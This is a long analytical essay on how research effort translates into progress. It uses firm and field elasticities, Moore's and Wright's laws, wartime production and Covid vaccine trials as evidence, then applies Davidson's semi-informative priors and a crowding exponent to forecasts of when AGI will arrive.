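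New recruits may also be less able than the people already working. Bloom and colleagues divided research spending by the average pay of college graduates, but as more people attend college, that average may cover a less selective group. In an appendix, they therefore repeat the calculations with wages growing one percentage point faster each year. Research productivity in the American economy still falls, but by 4.1% a year instead of roughly 5%, so this assumption could account for about a fifth of the measured decline.

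### One firm and a whole field

Even a perfect estimate of λ for one firm could be wrong for its field. Suppose each firm makes discoveries at a rate proportional to

x^a × X^b,

where x is its own effort and X is the effort of the whole field. If firms duplicate one another's work, b is negative. If they learn from one another while they work, b is positive. A small firm that doubles its effort barely changes X, so its own elasticity is a. If every firm doubles its effort, the field's elasticity is a + b. If the field doubles by adding new firms of the same size, the elasticity is 1 + b, because the new firms avoid the diminishing returns inside each existing one. The table uses an a of 0.5.

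| | One small firm doubles its effort | Every firm doubles its effort | The number of firms doubles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duplication (b = −0.2) | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| Independent firms (b = 0) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Learning from others (b = 0.2) | 0.5 | 0.7 | 1.2 |

A researcher who studied one firm would report 0.5 in all three cases. The value for the whole field ranges from 0.3 to 1.2, and in this example it depends more on how the field grows than on whether its firms help or hinder one another. Loury's model is the middle row, where a second firm doubles the combined hazard rate.

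Firm data can make duplicated research look like progress. When two firms race for the same patent, the one that spends more is more likely to win it, and its patent count rises even if its rival would have made the discovery a month later. Bloom and colleagues measured firms' ideas by growth in sales, market value or employment, all of which a firm can also raise by taking customers from a competitor. Both effects make λ higher for the firm than for the field.

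Spillovers, the benefits that one firm's research brings to others, have the opposite effect. They don't appear in the firm's own results, so its λ is lower than the field's. Earlier reviews of the effect of R&D on productivity often found that firms gained more from other organizations' research than from their own, although a 2010 review by Hall and colleagues found that the two gains were similar in size. Only some of the gains from others' research belong in λ. When a team uses a rival's result from ten years ago, it benefits from the existing level of technology, which is part of φ. Spillovers raise λ only when firms help one another while working on the same problems, for instance by sharing data or early results.

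Duplication is probably worst where firms keep their failures secret. In their appendix, Bloom and colleagues cite work by Ufuk Akcigit and Qingmin Liu suggesting that drug companies increasingly repeat one another's failed projects, which may explain part of the fall in research productivity. If the companies published those failures promptly, the field's λ would rise, though the increase might not be visible in a study of any one company's spending and patents.

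## Tests that separate calendar time from cumulative effort

Steady growth in research effort makes λ hard to estimate, and it also complicates forecasts based on counting failed trials. If effort per year grows exponentially, cumulative effort soon grows at the same rate, so its logarithm rises linearly with time. Past data then fit a trend in time about as well as a trend in cumulative effort, but the two trends give different forecasts once spending grows at a different rate. Economists have studied this problem mainly using manufactured goods, for which they have long records of both cost and output.

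### Moore's law and Wright's law

In its general form, Moore's law holds that the cost of a technology falls by a fixed percentage every year:

c = B × e^(−mt).

Theodore Wright, who studied aircraft factories, proposed in 1936 that cost instead falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles:

c = B × x^(−w).

Here c is the cost of one unit, t is time, x is the number of units ever made, and m and w set how quickly cost falls. B is a constant that can differ between the two laws.

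If the goal is to reach a certain cost, and effort means output per year, then η is 0 under Moore's law, because the date doesn't depend on output. Under Wright's law, reaching the goal takes a fixed total number of units, so a factory that makes twice as many each year gets there in half the time, and η is 1.

But if cumulative production x grows at a steady rate g, time is proportional to the logarithm of x. Devendra Sahal pointed out in 1979 that substituting one for the other turns Moore's law into Wright's law, with w = m/g. In the hypothetical example below, cumulative production doubles every three years and cost falls by 20% per doubling, or 7.2% a year.

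| Year | Cumulative production | Cost under Moore's law | Cost under Wright's law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 3 | 2 | 80 | 80 |
| 6 | 4 | 64 | 64 |
| 9 | 8 | 51 | 51 |
| 12, if growth stays the same | 16 | 41 | 41 |
| 12, if production to date doubles every year after year 9 | 64 | 41 | 26 |

Nine years of data can't show which law is right. Three years of faster growth would settle it.

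In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013), Nagy, Farmer and colleagues compared the laws on 62 technologies, including chemicals, computer hardware and energy, with 10 to 39 years of data on each. They fitted each law to the data up to a given year, used it to predict later costs, and repeated this for every possible starting year. Wright's law gave the best forecasts, but Moore's law was only slightly worse, mostly at long horizons. The differences between the laws were about a tenth as large as the differences between technologies. Cumulative production had grown roughly exponentially in almost every case, and the measured w was close to m/g, as Sahal's argument predicts.

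Wright's law also had an advantage in this comparison because its forecasts used actual production, which someone forecasting the future would also have to predict. Nagy and colleagues also tried a formula by the economist William Nordhaus that includes both time and production. It fitted past data well but predicted so badly that they dropped it, as we would expect if the data cannot separate the effects of time and production. They concluded that a proper test needs technologies whose production did not grow exponentially, and their database had too few.

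A later test, *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), again found only a slight advantage for Wright's law over Moore's law. When one law predicted too high a cost, the other usually did too, and by a similar amount. More data of the same kind would probably not help tell the two laws apart, and AI research has the same difficulty because its effort has also grown steadily.

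### American production in the Second World War

During World War II, weapons production jumped for reasons that had little to do with cost. *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?* (Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer, 2020) reports that American defense spending rose almost 30-fold between 1940 and 1942. The armed forces ordered what the fighting required, factories often ran at full capacity, and orders later leveled off and fell. Ford began making its M-20 armored car in May 1943, reached 400 a month by September, and had cut production sharply by the following spring, but the labor needed per car fell throughout.

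More production lowers costs, but in peacetime lower costs also raise production, because cheaper products sell more. Suppose cost falls by 5% a year because of progress elsewhere, and experience has no effect. Demand would grow by 5% a year even at a constant price, and the falling price adds another 5%. Production then grows by 10% a year, and an economist who fits Wright's law will find a w of 0.5, or a 29% fall in cost per doubling, when the true value is 0. Wartime data mostly avoid this error because orders depended little on price.

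Lafond and colleagues assembled three sets of data: monthly labor hours per unit for 152 series of aircraft, ships and vehicles; an early and a late unit cost for 523 military products; and monthly indices of contract prices for branches of the War Department. They combined the two laws into one,

c = B × x^(−w) × e^(−mt),

and estimated w and m from changes in cost. During the war, cumulative production grew quickly at first and then slowly, which makes it possible to separate them. Any fall in cost that continued at the same pace counts toward time, and any fall that slowed along with the growth of production counts toward experience.

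Experience and time contributed roughly equally. The table gives their shares, and also converts the estimates into η for a factory that makes the same number of units every month until cost reaches a target. After T months, the factory's cumulative production is growing at a rate of 1/T per month, so cost is falling at a rate of w/T + m. Making 1% more each month lowers the cost at any date by w%, which brings the target closer by w/(w/T + m) hundredths of a month. As a share of T, this is

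η = w / (w + mT).

| Data | Monthly fall in cost | Share due to time | Share due to experience | η, one-year target | η, three-year target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labor hours | 6.6% | 33% | 67% | 0.45 | 0.22 |
| Product costs | 0.8% | 60% | 40% | 0.53 | 0.28 |
| Contract prices | 0.8% | 54% | 46% | 0.69 | 0.42 |

Labor hours have the largest share of improvement due to experience but the lowest η. Experience in that dataset grew by an average of 20% a month, much faster than it would in a factory with constant output, so it had more opportunity to reduce hours. All the values of η fall as the target gets further away, because each doubling of experience takes longer than the last while the time trend continues. We can't extend this to decades. The labor data would give an η of 0.04 for a twenty-year target, but this assumes that the passage of time alone would cut hours per unit by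 a factor of nearly 200.

The estimates depend on how much each industry had produced before the war, which nobody recorded well. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2021), in the *Online Appendix for "Can stimulating demand drive costs down?"*, found that an error of a factor of two in these amounts would not change the main result. If the true amounts were a twentieth of their estimates, however, time would explain the whole fall in contract prices. The contract data also give the weakest evidence when each branch of the War Department has its own time trend. The effect of experience on contract prices then disappears, though the margin of error is wide, while the labor result hardly changes. The published version, *Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?* (2022), keeps the conclusion that experience and time had effects of similar size.

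The time trend in these results includes everything other than experience with the particular product. In the labor data, it lowers hours per unit by 2.2% a month, which is far too fast for progress that would have happened without the war. Factories were installing new machines, the government was paying for much more research, and companies were learning from one another. If that extra effort produced part of the time trend, doubling the whole war effort would have sped up progress more than doubling the output of one product would have, and the values of η in the table are too low for an entire economy. Lafond and colleagues tried adding total war production to the equation, but its effect differed in sign between datasets.

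A sudden expansion can also lower productivity before anyone learns from it. Field (2023), in *The decline of US manufacturing productivity between 1941 and 1948*, found that total factor productivity, which is output per combined unit of labor and capital, fell by 5.1% a year in American manufacturing between 1941 and 1945. Productivity can fall even while individual weapons get cheaper to make. A factory that switches from cars to bombers starts out inefficient and improves quickly, but it may still be less productive at the end of the war than when it made cars. Learning curves begin with the first bomber, so they omit the loss from switching. A research field that expands quickly may have a similar loss while it trains new recruits.

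Falling production costs are an imperfect stand-in for reaching a research goal. These factories were making weapons that already worked, often to a fixed design, and workers got some practice from every unit. Researchers may learn much less from a failed experiment, or more if it rules out a whole approach. Costs also fall gradually, so economists can measure progress each month, whereas a research program may have no visible progress until it succeeds. Output is also a poor measure of research effort. Lafond and colleagues had no monthly data on research spending for individual products, so they could not say how much of the effect of experience came from research that grew along with production. The wartime data are good evidence that both cumulative effort and other changes over time can matter, but the share due to each probably doesn't apply to research.

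### Covid-19 vaccines

The German company BioNTech began work on its Covid-19 vaccine on January 10, 2020, when Chinese health authorities released the genetic sequence of the virus. BioNTech and its American partner Pfizer started enrolling people in the main trial on July 27. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorized emergency use on December 11, 336 days after work began.

Some of the speed came from paying for steps before anyone knew they would be useful. The FDA generally expected data from at least three qualifying batches from each factory, along with evidence that the equipment worked, according to its 2020 briefing document for advisers, *Development, authorization and licensure of vaccines to prevent COVID-19*. Companies that waited for trial results before equipping a factory would have had to do all this afterwards. Suppose a factory costs $1 billion and takes a year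 to equip, and the vaccine has an even chance of working. Waiting reduces the expected cost to $500 million, because the company builds the factory only if the vaccine works. Building early costs the full $1 billion but saves a year if the vaccine works.

Pfizer and BioNTech also ran the second and third phases of testing as a single trial, instead of waiting for second-phase results before paying for the third. They first planned for 30,000 participants at 120 sites, according to *From Bench to the Clinic*, and ended up with 43,548 at 152 sites. *Practical handling of allergic reactions to COVID-19 vaccines*, a position paper from German and Austrian allergy societies, reports that the expansion came through a protocol amendment.

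A larger trial finishes sooner because the result depends on how many participants catch the disease. Participants received two doses 21 days apart, and the main count included only cases that began at least seven days after the second dose. By November 14 there were 170 such cases, 162 in the placebo group and 8 in the vaccine group. About 35,000 participants contributed 4,436 person-years of observation to this count, an average of 46 days each. If everyone had joined on the same day, the trial would have reached 170 cases after 21 + 7 + 46 = 74 days. Doubling the number of participants at the same infection rate would cut the 46 days to 23 but leave the other 28 unchanged. This is the formula T = S + P/E, with S = 28 days.

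The FDA also required a median follow-up of at least two months after the last dose. With the 21 days between doses, that takes about 82 days however many people join. In the table, the earliest application date is the later of the two dates, and η is calculated between each row and the row above it, using the number of participants as effort.

| Participants | 170 cases reached | η for reaching 170 cases | Earliest application | η for earliest application |
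|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15,000 | day 163 | | day 163 | |
| 30,000 (first plan) | day 95 | 0.77 | day 95 | 0.77 |
| 43,548 (actual) | day 74 | 0.67 | day 82 | 0.40 |
| 87,000 | day 51 | 0.54 | day 82 | 0 |
| 435,000 | day 33 | 0.28 | day 82 | 0 |

In this calculation, expanding the trial from 30,000 people to 43,548 brought the 170th case forward by 21 days but the application by only 13, because the application then had to wait for the safety requirement to be met. Recruiting even more people would not have brought the application any earlier. A researcher who counted every participant-day equally would have missed this limit.

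People actually joined over several weeks, and the trial took 110 days from the first enrollment to the November 14 analysis. By then, the median follow-up in the main safety group was about two months, so roughly half the group must have joined within the first four weeks. More trial sites could have sped up enrollment, but even if everyone had joined on the first day, the companies would have saved about four weeks out of eleven months.

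Adding participants to a vaccine trial can supply some kinds of safety data but not others. The main safety group included about 19,000 vaccinated people, enough for a roughly 85% chance of seeing at least one case of a reaction that affects one person in 10,000. With twice as many, the chance would be 98%. But a reaction that begins in the sixth week after vaccination can't be seen in people who are still in their first month, however many there are. Krause and Gruber (2020), in *Emergency Use Authorization of Covid Vaccines*, explain that harmful reactions to vaccines generally start within six weeks, and that two months of follow-up leaves time to observe and evaluate them. The second month might also show whether early protection was already fading.

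The two-month minimum was a decision about acceptable risk. Krause and Gruber, who were FDA officials, write that the agency generally requires at least six months of safety follow-up before it licenses a vaccine. Under that rule, the earliest application in the table would have come around day 204. Regulators shortened this serial step by accepting less information at first and collecting the rest later, and a larger trial budget could not have shortened it. The companies also could not control the infection rate. If participants had caught the virus at half the rate, reaching 170 cases would have taken 120 days instead of 74.

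### From the vaccine timeline to η

The doses and the follow-up took 82 of the 336 days from the sequence to authorization, or 24%. In the formula T = S + P/E, η is the share of the time spent on divisible work, so it was at most 0.76 for a further small increase in effort. The true value was probably much lower, because earlier trials had their own waiting periods and the FDA needed time to review the application.

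We know less about how much time the pandemic's extra money had already saved. Vaccines have usually taken around ten years to develop, so the time fell by a factor of about 11. If spending per year was 20 times the usual amount, η would be 0.80, and if it was 100 times, η would be 0.52. Both estimates are based on the whole reduction, but part of it came from shorter follow-up and a high infection rate rather than from money. They also compare one of the fastest successes with an average. Companies and governments were developing many other candidates at the same time, using several technologies, and some took much longer or failed. A fair estimate would include the money spent on those other candidates.

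Earlier research had also left much less to discover. Scientists had already tested vaccines in animals against two related coronaviruses and knew that the spike protein on the virus's surface was a main target for antibodies. In 2005, Katalin Karikó and Drew Weissman had shown that changing one of RNA's building blocks keeps the RNA from provoking a strong immune reaction. BioNTech's vaccine depended on such a change and on fatty particles that carry the RNA into cells, a delivery method that researchers had tested in mice by 2015. With these methods, the developers needed only the virus's genetic sequence to start designing a vaccine.

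Sustained work on RNA vaccines therefore began long before 2020. If we count from 2005, success took nearly 16 years, and spending rose sharply only in the last one. If that last stage had taken the usual ten years, the whole program would have taken 25, so the emergency effort shortened it by a little over a third. To estimate η for the program, we would need to know how much sooner researchers would have had a working RNA vaccine with more money from 2005 onward, and the events of 2020 provide no evidence on that.

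## The 2021 attempt to count trials toward AGI in years and researcher-years

A forecaster can work backwards from a successful vaccine, but all attempts to build AGI so far have failed. In a 2021 report for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, Davidson explicitly treated the unit for counting these failures, and the date to start counting from, as choices the forecaster has to make. Earlier writers had used the same mathematics, but as far as Davidson knew, none had treated the unit and starting date this way.

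The report's forecasts are designed to leave out most of what people know about AI. They are the forecasts someone would make if they had gone into isolation in 1956 and had since learned only how much time, labor and computing the field had used, and that nobody had built AGI.

### Laplace's rule of succession

The method extends a formula by the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. Suppose every trial has the same chance of success, and that before the first trial every value of this chance between 0 and 1 seems equally likely. After n trials with s successes, the probability that the next trial succeeds is

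(s + 1) / (n + 2).

This is the share of successes one would get by adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record.

Laplace applied his rule to the sunrise. According to *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011), he thought the Earth was 5,000 years old, counted 1,826,213 sunrises and got a probability of 1 in 1,826,215 that the sun would not rise the next day. Many critics called this absurd and rejected the rule, ignoring his accompanying explanation. The number is reasonable only for someone who knows the record of past sunrises but no astronomy. AGI forecasts made with the same rule have the same limitation.

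With 64 years of failure by the end of 2020, the rule gives AGI a probability of 1/66 in the next year. The probability of 16 more years of failure is 65/66 × 66/67 × … × 80/81, or 80%, so the rule gives a 20% probability of AGI by the end of 2036.

Davidson thought this was too high. The rule gives a 50% chance of success in the first year and a 91% chance within ten years, although ambitious research projects almost never succeed that quickly. The ten-year figure also depends on the arbitrary choice of how long a trial lasts. It falls to 83% if a trial is two years and rises to 99% if a trial is a month.

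### Adding some information

In place of Laplace's fixed starting point, Davidson lets the forecaster choose the first-trial probability, the number of imaginary or "virtual" successes, the start date and the trial definition. Laplace's starting belief is an "uninformative prior", a probability that uses no evidence about the subject. Davidson calls the new version a semi-informative prior because it uses a little evidence from other technologies. If the first-trial probability is 1/N and there are v virtual successes, then after n failures the next trial succeeds with probability

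1 / (N + n/v).

Laplace's rule is the case where N is 2 and v is 1. Davidson's central values are 300 and 1. When v is 1, the probability of success within the next m trials is

m / (N − 1 + n + m),

so the forecast for 2036 is 16 / (299 + 64 + 16), or 4.2%.

The number of virtual successes determines how much each failure lowers the forecast. If the first-trial probability is 1/100, 100 years of failure lower the yearly chance of success to 1/200 with one virtual success, to 1/300 with half a virtual success, and only to 1/110 with ten.

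The first-trial probability matters more, and there is little evidence for it. Davidson listed eleven ambitious technologies and discoveries that scientific fields had achieved, which took a median of 75 years. Because the list leaves out failures, Davidson cautiously read it as a 25% chance of AGI within a century, which corresponds to a first-trial probability of 1/300. There is better data on famous mathematical conjectures, which have about a 1 in 170 chance of being solved each year, but solving one is not much like building AGI. Davidson preferred a range of 1/1,000 to 1/100, which gives forecasts of 1.5% to 8.9% when trials are counted in calendar years.

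Changing the start date from 1956 to 2000, roughly when $1 billion could first buy as much computing power as a human brain may have, raises the central forecast only to 4.8%. Starting in 5000 BC, on the argument that people have always tried to automate their work, lowers it to 0.2%. This last count isn't believable because it treats a year in the Bronze Age as equal to a year in the 1990s, so Davidson also weighted each year by population, economic growth or technological progress. With this weighting, the period before 1956 contains only 139 to 220 modern years' worth of trials, and the forecast is about 3%.

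### Three ways to count researchers' work

Switching from years to months doesn't change the forecast if the first-trial probability changes to match, because it only cuts the same quantity into smaller pieces. Switching from years to researchers' work can change it, because a year with more researchers may contain more trials. Davidson compared three definitions of a trial:

- one researcher-year
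- a 1% increase in the number of researchers within a calendar year, with the count starting again each year
- a 1% increase in the total number of researcher-years so far

Suppose a field has done 1,000 researcher-years of work and is about to do 1,000 more. It can employ 1,000 people for one year or 100 people for ten.

| Trial definition | Trials with 1,000 people for one year | Trials with 100 people for ten years |
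|---|---|---|
| One researcher-year | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 1% more researchers within a year | 694 | 4,628 |
| 1% more total researcher-years | 70 | 70 |

The rows can't be compared because each definition has its own first-trial probability. In the middle row, the slow program gets almost seven times as many trials as the fast one. The other two definitions give both programs the same number of trials, although people in the slow one could use each year's results to plan the next. Davidson preferred to count increases in the total, but noted in an appendix that this definition "omits the benefits of spreading out research over serial time."

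Suppose each researcher-year counts as one trial and the number of researchers grows exponentially, by 11% a year. Each year then adds about 11% to the total number of trials so far. After a long run of failures, the formula gives a chance of 0.11/1.11, or about 10%, of success in the next year, and this chance is the same after a thousand years of failure as after a hundred. This definition of a trial also puts nearly all the probability of AGI into a period of about 20 years, which Davidson thought far too precise for a goal of unknown difficulty.

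If a trial is defined as a 1% increase in the total, steady growth produces the same number of trials every year, and the yearly chance of success keeps falling as failures accumulate. The within-year definition also gave plausible results, but Davidson saw no simple way to relate it to economists' models of research.

### The derivation from Jones's model

Davidson starts from Jones's production function with λ set to 1,

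dA/dt = δ × E × A^φ,

where A is the level of AI technology and E is the number of researchers. Dividing both sides by A^φ and adding up over time gives

A^(1−φ) / (1 − φ) = δ × R,

where R is the total number of researcher-years so far. Solving for A gives

A = k × R^m, with m = 1/(1 − φ) and k a constant.

The derivation also assumes that φ is below 1, which Davidson supports with data from Bloom and colleagues, and that every 1% increase in A has the same unknown chance of producing AGI. A 1% increase in R always raises A by the same percentage (2.01% if φ is 0.5), so the chance of producing AGI is also the same for every 1% increase in R. The value of φ affects how much technology improves per trial, but the chance per trial is unknown anyway, so counting trials doesn't require knowing φ.

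The assumption about λ matters more. Adding up E over the years gives total researcher-years, but if λ is below 1, we would have to add up E^λ instead, and the answer would depend on how many people worked at the same time.

The assumption about 1% increases in A also has a large effect. A field with constant staff adds 10% to its total in its 11th year, or about ten trials, but only 1%, or one trial, in its 101st. This decline reflects a belief that the effort needed for AGI could be almost any order of magnitude, so that going from 1,000 researcher-years to 2,000 is as promising as going from a million to two million. Crowding plays no part, because λ is 1. Davidson's alternative was to give every equal absolute increase in A the same chance of success, but that would make each successive 1% of progress more likely to bring a major breakthrough, and Davidson saw no sign of this.

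### Why the forecast doubled

The first-trial probability for calendar years came from other research fields, most of which were also growing. Davidson therefore set the first-trial probability for researcher-years so that counting in either unit would give the same forecast for a field growing at a typical rate. Davidson took the typical rate to be 4.3% a year, the average growth of American research effort from 1930 to 2014. The number of AI researchers had probably grown faster. Estimates ranged from 3% to 21% a year, and Davidson chose 11%, based on the growth of peer-reviewed AI papers over two decades.

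At 11% growth, the total grows by another 1% about 2.5 times as often as at 4.3%, since ln 1.11 / ln 1.043 is 2.48. The 64 years of failure therefore count as 159 typical years, and the next 16 years count as 40. The formula gives 40 / (299 + 159 + 40), or 8%. The table shows the same calculation for other growth rates.

| Growth in AI researchers | Failures by 2020, in typical years | Trials from 2021 to 2036, in typical years | Probability of AGI by 2036 |
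|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 45 | 11 | 3% |
| 4.3% | 64 | 16 | 4% |
| 7% | 103 | 26 | 6% |
| 11% | 159 | 40 | 8% |
| 21% | 290 | 72 | 11% |

Counting researchers' work raises the forecast from 4% to 8% only because AI is growing faster than the typical field. If the typical growth rate were 8.6%, which is at the high end for individual fields, the researcher-based forecast would be 5.1%. Faster growth also adds to the count of past failures, so with these formulas the forecast for 2036 can't exceed 20%, however fast the field grows.

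Davidson also counted each 1% increase in the most computing anyone had used to develop a single AI system as a trial. By 2020 the record was OpenAI's language model GPT-3, which cost about $4.6 million to train. Computing was getting cheaper and budgets were rising, so many more trials lay ahead, and the central forecast was 15%. This forecast is an average that gives half its weight to a count starting much later, which leaves out most of the failed trials. Without the late start, it would have been about 12%.

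### The final mixture and what has happened since

To make an overall forecast, Davidson gave initial weights of 30% each to calendar years, researcher-years and computing, and 10% to the possibility that AGI can never be built. Because AGI had not been built by 2020, the weights then shifted toward the options that had given it a lower chance by that date. The calendar-year count had given an 18% chance and the researcher-year count 35%. If these two had been the only options and had started with equal weights, 64 years of failure would have moved the weights to 56% and 44%. The full mixture gave a 7.5% chance of AGI by 2036, which Davidson rounded to 8%, and a 20% chance by 2100. The 2036 figure ranged from 1% with less favorable inputs to 18% with more favorable ones.

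AI companies have since expanded much faster than the central forecast assumed. Davidson's mixture assumed that the largest training run would cost $1 billion by 2036, and a more cautious case assumed $100 million. The capital received by some frontier companies has been tripling each year. If spending on the largest run had grown at that rate from GPT-3's $4.6 million, it would have passed $100 million in 2023 and $1 billion in 2025. The wider research field has grown more slowly. AI publications grew 9% a year from 2013 to 2024, and the researcher-based forecast would be 7% at that growth rate.

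The framework's forecast falls as time passes without AGI. Five more failures, for 2021 to 2025, would lower the probability of AGI by 2036 to 2.9% with calendar years and 5.5% with researcher-years. Davidson calculated that the overall forecast would fall from 8.0% to 4.6%. Only faster growth in people or computing could raise it, however much AI systems improved during those years. By 2026 this was a serious limitation. The review *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that semi-informative priors generally give later dates than models based on technical trends, though the gap narrows considerably with some inputs. It describes them as useful mainly as a check, because the technical models may share the same errors.

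### Objections to the model

The most common objection is that AGI can't have had the same chance of success in 1957 as in 2020. Davidson answered it in the report and again in a reply to two of its academic reviewers, Alan Hájek and Jeremy Strasser. Some online commenters made the objection more strongly, using the example of the electric light. Inventors in ancient Greece could not have made a light bulb, however many of them tried, and by the time Thomas Edison was testing thousands of filament materials, other inventors had been improving electric lamps for decades. A defender of the model replied that each material Edison tested had a similar small chance of working. Scherer's model of independent attempts fits that search for a filament, but not the century of work that made the search possible.

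Davidson's replies included starting the count later, once success has become possible, and modeling AGI as several achievements, all of them necessary. The second approach makes success in the early years very unlikely, but if the chance of AGI within the first century is held at 25%, it raises the calendar-year forecast for 2036 from 4.2% to 5.4% with two achievements and to 6.9% with a hundred. Requiring the achievements to come one after another gives similar results after about 50 years.

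These results depend on not knowing how many achievements are missing. If three independent achievements remain, and each has the 20% chance from Laplace's rule, the chance of all three by 2036 is 0.2³, or 0.8%. The sequential version also allows at most one step per trial. If a trial is a calendar year, ten steps take at least ten years. If it is a researcher-year, a thousand people could in principle finish all ten within days. Davidson's reply shows that the shape of the early forecast matters little, but it doesn't settle which unit to use for steps that must happen in order.

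The reviewers also suggested setting the first-trial probability by other comparisons, such as ancient ambitions like immortality or turning lead into gold, hard business problems, and the time from the first idea of a technology to a working version, as with computers from Charles Babbage to Alan Turing. Davidson did not know what values these would give. The first-trial probability affects the forecast more than the unit does, since raising it from 1/1,000 to 1/100 multiplies the calendar-year forecast by six, while switching to researcher-years only doubles it. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), an illustrated explanation of the report, makes a similar criticism and calls the constant chance of success a dubious assumption. It also gives Davidson's first-trial probability as 4%, but that figure is his calendar-year forecast for 2036. A first-trial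 probability of 4% would raise that forecast to 15%.

The economist Robin Hanson, another reviewer, began *Review of “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2020) by contrasting ideal mathematical papers, which state their assumptions at the start, with papers that scatter them through the text. Davidson's value for the exponent λ is a good example of a scattered assumption, since it appears only in a footnote. He leaves λ at 1 there on the grounds that a lower value would slow progress in AI and in the typical field by the same proportion. That is correct while both grow at steady rates, because the forecast then depends only on the ratio of those rates.

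## Which elasticities justify which count

Davidson's reason for leaving λ at 1 works only if a trial is a percentage increase in the research done so far. If each unit of research has the same chance of producing AGI, the forecast depends heavily on λ. To compare these two ways of counting trials, we need a measure of past research that can equal calendar years, researcher-years or something in between. The calculations below are our own unless we name a source, and they forecast from the end of 2020, as Davidson did.

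Let elapsed effort be

H = ∫ E^λ dt,

so that each year adds E^λ to the total. If λ is 0, every year adds 1, however many people work in it, and H counts calendar years. If λ is 1, H counts researcher-years. If λ is 0.5, a year with a hundred times the staff adds ten times as much. With constant effort, H is E^λ × T, which gives the earlier formula T = Q/E^λ.

### An equal chance per unit of effort

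Suppose every unit of elapsed effort has the same unknown chance of producing AGI, roughly as in Scherer's search among many independent long shots, with λ allowing for crowding. A year's chance of success is then proportional to E^λ, so recent years count for more than early ones unless λ is 0.

To get a forecast from this, we need a rule that doesn't depend on how finely we divide effort into trials. Laplace's rule isn't one, as Davidson pointed out. Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace’s rule*, get around the problem by making the trials shorter and shorter. After ten years without an earthquake, Laplace's rule gives another ten quiet years a chance of 2/3 with one ten-year trial, 11/21 with ten yearly trials and 1/2 in the limit. In general, the limiting chance of no success in a further time t, after a time T without any, is

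1 / (1 + t/T).

The formula is equivalent to assuming that successes arrive at an unknown rate r, and that after T without success the probability density of r is T × e^(−rT). For a given r, the chance of no success in a further t is e^(−rt). Averaging this chance over the density of r gives T/(T + t).

If we count effort instead of time, the probability of AGI by the end of 2036 is the share of all effort from 1956 to 2036 that falls in the last 16 years. The table uses Davidson's growth rate of 11% a year for the number of AI researchers.

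| λ | Share of 1956–2020 effort in the last ten years | AGI by 2036, scale-free rule | AGI by 2036, typical-field prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (calendar years) | 16% | 20% | 4% |
| 0.25 | 28% | 39% | 13% |
| 0.5 | 42% | 57% | 31% |
| 0.75 | 55% | 72% | 54% |
| 1 (researcher-years) | 65% | 81% | 73% |

The scale-free figures are too high to use as forecasts. Sevilla and Erdil warn that their rule, like Laplace's, predicts success too soon when there is good reason to expect a long wait. The last column therefore uses the formula

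h / (B + H + h),

where H is the elapsed effort up to 2020, h is what the next 16 years add, and B is the amount at which a forecaster in 1956 would have given AGI an even chance. To set B, we assume that a typical field starts with as many researchers as AI had in 1956, grows by 4.3% a year and has a 25% chance of success in its first century. The growth rate and the 25% are Davidson's. This prior lowers every forecast, but it makes the choice of λ matter even more.

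For the ten-year share, calendar years are the better approximation when λ is below about 0.46, and researcher-years are better when it is above. At that value, the correct share is 40%, which is 25 percentage points above the calendar-year figure and 25 below the researcher-year figure.

This crossover depends on the field's growth rate, the forecasts we compare, and the prior. It is 0.53 if the field grows by 4.3% a year and 0.36 if it grows by 21%. At 11% growth, it is 0.40 if we compare the scale-free forecasts instead of the ten-year shares, and 0.58 if we use the typical-field prior. A λ between roughly 0.4 and 0.6 is therefore not a good reason to pick either count, and a forecaster who believes λ is in that range would do better to add up E^λ directly.

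Davidson rejected counting individual researcher-years because it puts most of the probability of AGI into about twenty years. This objection is weaker at a lower λ. With the typical-field prior, the middle half of the probability falls between 2005 and 2026 if λ is 1, between 2012 and 2053 if λ is 0.5, and between 2056 and 2856 if λ is 0. The four-decade spread at λ = 0.5 still seems too narrow for a goal of unknown difficulty, but not absurdly so.

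With a high λ, the forecast hardly depends on the start date or on how much weight the early record gets. If we ignore everything before 2010, the scale-free forecast for 2036 rises from 20% to 62% with calendar years, but only from 81% to 87% with researcher-years, because so few people worked in the early decades. A forecaster may have good reason to give the early record less weight. In *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty*, Wu (2026) models someone who divides a fixed budget of effort among approaches of unknown quality, so a failure could mean that the approach was bad or that the problem is hard. If researchers spent decades on approaches they later abandoned, those years are weaker evidence that AGI is difficult than the same number of years spread over many approaches.

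### An equal chance per 1% increase

Davidson used Jones's model to justify giving every 1% increase in total researcher-years the same chance of success. Cotton-Barratt reaches a similar rule without a model of technological progress, in a series of posts for the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. The posts cover problems such as fusion power or machine superintelligence, where we don't know even the order of magnitude of the work required. As a rough test, a problem is of this kind if we would put no more than 30% probability on any tenfold range of difficulty.

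If we draw our beliefs about difficulty on a logarithmic scale, the curve is then wide and fairly smooth, and Cotton-Barratt treats it as flat between a lower limit x and an upper limit y. The chance of success by the time total resources reach z is

ln(z/x) / ln(y/x),

so every doubling of the total has the same chance, judged before work begins.

Now measure the total in elapsed effort, and suppose that effort has been growing steadily at a rate g for a long time. Each year adds g to the logarithm of E, and therefore λg to the logarithm of H. If c is the chance of success per unit of ln H, the chance per year is c × λ × g. We don't know c, but other research fields provide an estimate of p, the yearly chance of success in a typical field, which grows at a rate g₀. Since p = c × λ × g₀, the yearly chance for AI is

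c × λ × g = p × g/g₀.

λ has dropped out. If λ is low, typical fields made little progress each year, so each 1% of progress must have had a higher chance of success to produce the record we observe. AI also makes little progress each year, and the two effects cancel. The ratio g/g₀ is the factor of 2.48 behind Davidson's 8% forecast.

This result depends on estimating c from other fields. After many failures, the scale-free rule also gives each 1% increase in elapsed effort the same chance of success, but it fixes that chance at about 1% without using data from other fields. A lower λ then means fewer 1% increases per year, with no rise in the chance per increase to compensate. Davidson's first-trial probability of 1/300 per calendar year corresponds to a chance of about 0.08% for each 1% increase.

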